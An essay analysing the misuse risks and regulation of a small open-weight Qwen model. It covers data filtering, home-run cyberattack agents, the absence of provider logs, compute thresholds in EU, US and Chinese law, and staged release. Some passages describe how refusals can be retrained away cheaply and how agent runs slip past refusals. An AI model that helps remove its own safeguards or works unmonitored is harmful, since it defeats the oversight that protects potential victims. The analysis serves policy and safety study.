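The best-known experiment of this kind is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

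However, those models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. This is a particular problem with a very long context window, because a user could supply a small library of technical papers instead of retraining the model. The 35B model's weakness at combining facts from long texts would limit this, but that weakness isn't a safeguard, and each new generation is likely to reduce it.

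Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can leave out much of the specialist literature on dangerous pathogens without harming a general assistant. But attacking software takes mostly the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a filter strong enough to prevent cyber misuse would probably ruin the model for programming, its most common use at home. It is unclear whether Qwen filtered dangerous material from the 35B model's training data. If it didn't, filtering the data now wouldn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

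### Whole code bases and long agent runs

At about ten tokens a line, a million-token context would hold around 100,000 lines of code, enough for many complete programs. A model that can read all that code at once can look for flaws that depend on several distant files. The code's owner and an intruder would write much the same prompt, so it's often impossible to tell the purpose from the prompt alone.

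Refusals are even less useful in agent runs, because most individual steps look like ordinary technical work. In CAISI's exploit tasks, for example, GLM-5.2 kept working without objecting. A hosted provider that sees the entire sequence may recognise the pattern and cut off the account, but on a private machine the only record is one the user can delete.

Home hardware can also handle long runs. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt. At the speed Hardware Corner measured with 131K tokens of input, an RTX 5090 could read 100 million tokens in just under nine hours. The run would take less time if it reused stored text and more if the model wrote long answers.

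The model's ability is a tighter limit than the hardware. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models at the time, stalled around step 11 of the 32. CAISI ran that model on data-centre chips, and the much smaller 35B model would presumably not get as far. AISI's simulated network also had no active defenders, so a real network should be harder.

For now, the million-token window adds little to this risk. The 35B model is slow and unreliable with very long texts, so attackers would probably gain more from a stronger model with a shorter window. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has a native context of a million tokens, removes one of the technical obstacles.

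The lack of an outside record can also hurt honest users. If a home agent deletes files or sends a private document to the wrong address, no provider can spot the mistake or help reconstruct what happened. Users could restore some of that protection by running the agent in a sandbox, as one of the home users did, and keeping logs on a separate machine.

### How far home models trail the strongest ones

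Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one scale. Qwen3.5-Flash scores 144 on it, and the best model scores 173. Qwen3.5-Flash ranked 28th of 165 models at its release and now ranks 106th of 248.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3.5-Flash | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | 84% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 82% | 97% |
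| SimpleQA Verified | Recall of facts | 20% | 94% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | Puzzles in unfamiliar games | 20% | 95% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated business | $463 | $16,843 |

Flash is fairly close to the best models on exam questions, but far behind on factual recall, unfamiliar puzzles and a long business simulation. The simulation is the most relevant to misuse by agents, because it requires a model to pursue a goal over many steps. A four-bit copy run at home would probably do slightly worse than Flash.

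In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent. Epoch warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

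Epoch's data for that estimate end in August 2025, and it doesn't appear to have published an update, but its index allows a rough one. On that index, o1 (December 2024) scores 142.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scores 144.6. The 35B model, released in February 2026, scores 144, so it was about 11 to 14 months behind the best models when it came out. That is at the upper end of Epoch's range or slightly beyond it. It is now 20 to 24 months behind the best models of December 2026. Qwen4-35B-A3B is too new to include in these estimates.

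Larger open models are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the best have trailed it by an average of four months since January 2026, while CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The two estimates use different benchmarks, and Epoch counts only the most capable open models.

Several groups have separately measured the gap in cyber skills. AISI tested models on the simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by four to seven months, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. These estimates don't clearly show that the gap is still narrowing, because the testers used different tasks.

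A small gap in months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 later reached 32, according to CAISI. AISI cautions that its own figures don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

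No comparable cyber test of the 35B model seems to exist. If the model lags about as much in cyber tasks as it does overall, a home user has cyber abilities that the leading companies first offered about a year before its release, but without those companies' monitoring.

### Evidence of real misuse

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Software companies originally designed these tools for security teams to test their own networks. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals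 and state-sponsored groups use it.

The tools the NCSC described exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability, but they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. The agency said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC bases this on incidents that organisations reported, so it is strong evidence that attackers use open models, but weak evidence about small models on private machines. In Martin's account, the agency doesn't name the models, give their sizes or say where attackers run them. "Open models" could mean a 35B model on a gaming card, a much larger one on rented servers, or one that a commercial host sells by the token. Illegal resellers offer access to hosted models, so some attackers evidently prefer those despite the controls.

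Attackers have little financial reason to choose a small model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Because a large open model is so cheap to rent, an attacker who uses a home machine instead gains mainly secrecy, which may be enough for someone who fears that a hosting company might keep logs.

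Individual cases rarely settle the question. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. A specialist at Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the case, thought someone with no ransomware skills could do the same. An analyst at another company pointed to basic errors, including a bitcoin address the model may have invented. The article does not identify the model.

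A model running on an attacker's own machine leaves no provider logs, so investigators often depend on the attacker's mistakes. Axios lists exposed servers and prompts left inside malware among the clues. Careful users would leave fewer clues, so the absence of confirmed cases involving the 35B model doesn't show that nobody has misused it. Still, there is some reason to expect small models to be a minor part of the problem. Lawfare argues that open models are already very useful for offensive cyber work, but its example is Kimi 2.5, which is far too large for a gaming card.

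Withholding a small model like the 35B would prevent little harm, because a person set on misuse can already get a more capable open model. The counterargument is that a small model can run where nobody else can see it, and that each new small model will be able to do what today's large ones can. The first argument is stronger for the February model, but the second gains force if home models continue to trail the frontier by only about a year.

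### What private access makes possible

AISI warns about these risks but also lists substantial benefits. People can run an open model privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for the computing. They can also rely on their copy, because no provider can change or retire it.

Privacy is the benefit of running a model locally that is most closely tied to long context. A lawyer's case files, a clinic's records or a company's unreleased code may be too sensitive to send to any outside service, even one with a strict privacy policy. With a local model, the user doesn't have to trust a provider's staff, security or government. The documents still need protection on the user's machine, and an agent with web access can leak them, but the user controls both the machine and the agent.

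Independence from a provider matters to ordinary users as well as researchers. Alibaba offered a successor to Qwen3.5-Flash less than two months after launching it, and a business that had tested its work on one hosted version might have to test again after each change. A downloaded copy from February 2026 will give the same quality of answers for as long as someone has hardware to run it, but it will also keep the same faults.

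Open weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai couldn't see the test questions or change the model during the evaluation.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, because a hosted service that returns only text doesn't expose the model's internal state. To find out why DeepSeek's version of Llama had become so easy to mislead, Deniz and colleagues compared the internal states of retrained versions with those of the original as the models processed 50 deceptive prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, DeepSeek's version averaged 0.09, while a version retrained by a different method averaged 0.83. This suggests that DeepSeek's training had reorganised the model rather than just changed its style.

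A developer could preserve part of this benefit without a public release by giving selected researchers private access to its weights. But the developer would then choose who examined its model and on what terms. Private access also wouldn't help a clinic or law firm that wants to keep its files on site.

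## What laws and policies can reach

Most AI laws place duties on the company that develops a model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company, and nobody can recall the copies that are on computers around the world. The table shows who has duties for this model under the main AI laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Alibaba | Sites that host the files | Person running it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
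| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and summary of training data | None for hosting alone | None for personal use |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | None | None | None |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Only for services to the public in mainland China | None for hosting alone | None for private use |

The US state laws do not cover the model because they apply only above a very high threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

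### Estimating the training compute

The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Qwen doesn't appear to have published the number of training tokens for Qwen3.5. It gave 36 trillion for the previous generation, Qwen3. With that as a stand-in, the 35B model took

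6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about 15 times the estimated training compute for this model. The US state laws use 10²⁶, about 154 times the estimate. Alibaba would have needed 556 trillion training tokens to reach the lower threshold, so the missing figure hardly matters.

The formula leaves out attention, which would have raised the total to about 3 × 10²⁴ if Alibaba had trained the model entirely on texts of 262,144 tokens. But developers do most of their training on much shorter texts.

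The same sum for the other open Qwen3.5 models, again with 36 trillion tokens, gives:

| Model | Active parameters | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 6% |

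Even the 397B model probably stays below both thresholds. The dense 27B model comes closest because all its parameters are active.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based and even if the model is free. The 35B model counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. These guidelines, described in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, cover models that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

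Article 53 of the Act gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give documentation to businesses that build products with the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The European Commission (2025) explains that businesses need the documentation to build a model into their products and meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply either kind of documentation. A model qualifies for this exemption only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Apache 2.0 grants all these rights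 and the model card supplies the information, so the 35B model almost certainly qualifies.

CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the provider must not monetise the model. Alibaba sells the hosted Qwen3.5-Flash, but users can download and run the 35B model without buying Flash. The exemption therefore probably still applies to the 35B model, though it wouldn't cover Flash.

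The copyright policy and the training-data summary are still required for open models, as inno3's *Open source and AI* points out. It is unclear whether Alibaba has met these duties for the 35B model. Neither duty would require Alibaba to test the model for misuse or make its safeguards harder to remove.

The Act covers those subjects in its stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10²⁵ training operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and they lose the open-source exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example for its abilities or number of users. It could in principle designate the 35B model, which would give Alibaba new duties but wouldn't change copies already on private machines.

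The European Commission has expected providers to comply since 2 August 2025, and it gained the power to fine them a year later. Alibaba sells cloud services in Europe, so a fine would be a credible threat. But foreign developers don't need a representative in the EU for open models without systemic risk.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The guidelines, which aren't legally binding, set the threshold at one third of the original training compute. For the 35B model, that is about 2.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to train it on 12 trillion more tokens. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Retraining the model on 300 million tokens, the amount *Deep Ignorance* used in its attacks on filtered models, would take about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, one forty-thousandth of the threshold.

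### Three US state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about the model when it releases it. If the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an unsupervised cyberattack that kills more than 50 people.

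The final version of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions and much the same wording as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, risk plans from 2028 |
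| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

All three states give developers 24 hours to report an incident if lives are in immediate danger. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

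Alibaba's location wouldn't exempt it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the California and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. Alibaba also easily exceeds the revenue threshold. But the duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. If Alibaba trained a flagship with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report on the flagship but not on the 35B model. Both states encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

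For larger models, the laws do cover open weights, because they define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. Some provisions still fit hosted models better. The risk plans must cover the security of unreleased weights, which is irrelevant once a developer has published them. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of a model that leads to injury, but an open licence authorises modification. A developer would have to report a catastrophe caused with its open frontier model, but it might never learn what happened on a private machine.

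The original RAISE Act also covered smaller models that a developer trained to imitate a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million, a figure from Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version has no such clause. The 35B model would probably have fallen below that threshold anyway. On chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, training it with 6.5 × 10²³ operations would take 450,000 chip-hours and cost about $900,000.

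Federal policy could still weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act". Like the state laws, it is aimed at the largest frontier developers, which would hire auditors licensed by the federal government.

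### China's rules

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since 1 September 2025, further rules have required services to label AI-generated content.

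China's rules for generative AI services mainly control what people in China see. They exclude organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, and they don't require developers to get approval just to publish weights. Alibaba's chat service in China has to comply, but the rules don't apply to someone in Germany running the 35B model on a gaming PC.

China has the most direct power over future Qwen releases because it can order a company on its own territory to keep a model private. It has no such power over copies of the February model outside the country.

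### Why compute thresholds miss small models

Legislators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and because the thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but warned that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require further legislation.

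Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A mixture-of-experts model needs training compute only for its active parameters. Better data and methods produce a more capable model with the same compute. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, and none of the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. After release, users can improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer, and that extra compute doesn't count either.

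These savings add up. At its release, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B matched the best models from about a year earlier on Epoch AI's index. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with any given ability.

The problem now affects the strongest models too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that total covers later training as well as the first stage. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

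The disclosure also means that forecasts of how many models the state laws will cover may be too high, since Anthropic says outsiders have generally overestimated its compute. Crowell & Moring cite one such forecast of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ since June and expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal more credible. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B would still be far below the lower threshold. A threshold low enough to include it, such as 5 × 10²³, would also cover a great many harmless models.

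A limit could instead use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to act as an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that leading developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure. They would not exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

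One advantage of loss is that outsiders can measure it for open models. Anyone can test how well the base version of the 35B model predicts text, while its training compute can only be estimated. However, Pachocki's limits would be voluntary and concern the most advanced models.

Low compute needs also make international agreements harder to enforce. backslashN describes a plan in which developers could safely publish their training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. The plan fails if unmonitored clusters are large enough to train dangerous models. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could train the 35B model in about 19 days. A cluster that small would be much harder for inspectors to track than the giant data centres used to train the largest models.

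### Testing before release

If nobody can recall a model, the best time to look for dangerous abilities is before its release. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some future models may be too dangerous to publish and that developers should assess the risks first. A developer who mistakenly waits loses some months of benefits but can still release the model later, while a developer who mistakenly releases it cannot take it back.

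Such a test would have to cover more than the model Alibaba shipped, because users can remove its refusals. Testers should retrain the model to comply with harmful requests and then measure what it can do.

The 35B model would probably have passed, since stronger open models were already available. People who oppose withholding models argue that it leaves a few companies in control of the strongest ones.

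If a future home model fails, the EU could ban companies from offering it in Europe, and the US could pass a similar law, but neither can prevent a Chinese company from publishing the model's files in China. One country's ban would mostly deter businesses, which have reputations and customers to lose. A rule based on tested abilities instead of compute would at least cover small models, but it would also require testing many harmless ones. Developers could reduce that work by giving each model a short test first and fully evaluating only those that do well on it.

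### Releasing in stages

As a compromise, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones over the following months, watching for misuse before it released the full model in November. A developer today could first offer a model as a hosted service, fix the faults customers find, and then publish the weights.

Alibaba published the 35B weights immediately. Offering the model only as a hosted service for the first few weeks could have exposed ordinary defects, such as the faulty tool-call template, and shown how people tried to misuse the model while Alibaba could still block them.

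The final stage of a staged release is as irreversible as an immediate release, so staging mainly provides extra time. It works best if Alibaba's many competitors also wait. A rough version of staging already exists for small models, because leading companies offer similar abilities on their servers about a year before those abilities reach a gaming PC. Governments and security teams can use that year to find out what the next home models will be able to do.

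### Duties for hosting sites

Most people download models from a few large sites. Hugging Face has offices in the US and France, so regulators there can reach it much more easily than they can reach Alibaba. A law could require these sites to verify uploaders, label altered models clearly, or remove versions made for harmful purposes.

Current laws require little of these sites. The three state laws impose duties on developers, and under the EU AI Act the provider is the company that publishes the model, not the site that stores it. The Digital Services Act requires hosts in the EU to respond to reports of illegal content, but the 35B model isn't illegal.

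Removal would do little to stop determined users. A four-bit copy of about 20 GB takes less than half an hour to download at 100 megabits per second, and people can share it directly with one another. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive forum, but copies remained available elsewhere. The 35B model is also harder to block automatically than a known image or video. Each new compression produces a different file, so a list of digital fingerprints would quickly go out of date.

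Clear labels could still help people who would otherwise pick an altered version by mistake. Removing altered versions is harder to justify, because security researchers also use models that don't refuse. Rules for companies that rent out computing power might prevent more harm than rules for download sites, because they would apply to the larger open models.

### Monitoring without restrictions

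In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being because there was too little evidence to justify it. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if the risks grew. The NTIA compared open models with alternatives such as closed models and ordinary internet searches to judge how much harm open weights add.

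US policy has since become friendlier to open models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the NTIA's study. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would adopt them instead of Chinese ones. The administration kept some monitoring by asking CAISI, the government's testing centre, to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese ones.

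Monitoring works better for a foreign open model than any rule that needs the developer's cooperation, because CAISI can test the files on its own, as it did with GLM-5.2. But testing covers only what testers choose to examine, and governments have limited ways to act on the results. If CAISI found that a downloaded model gave real help with biological weapons, it could warn laboratories and security agencies, but it couldn't withdraw the model.

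### Making society more resilient

The remaining approach is to assume that capable models will spread and to make attacks less likely to succeed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to be central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think preventing their spread can be the main plan. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out the wider view that AI is a powerful technology comparable to electricity or the internet.

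For cyberattacks, resilience means installing security updates quickly, limiting what each account can do and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. For biology, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early. These measures work whether an attacker uses Qwen, a rented American model or no AI at all, and they require nothing from Alibaba. The National Cyber Security Centre believes good security practice would stop nearly all recent AI-assisted attacks.

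The main objection is that defence is slow and uneven. A large bank can repair a flaw within days, while a small hospital may depend on equipment that its maker no longer updates. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because a new virus can't be patched and a vaccine takes months at best. Someone who thinks a future home model could help cause a pandemic therefore has good reason to also want a way to stop that model's release. Kapoor and colleagues also favour a broad set of defences, including making the models themselves safer, over resilience alone.
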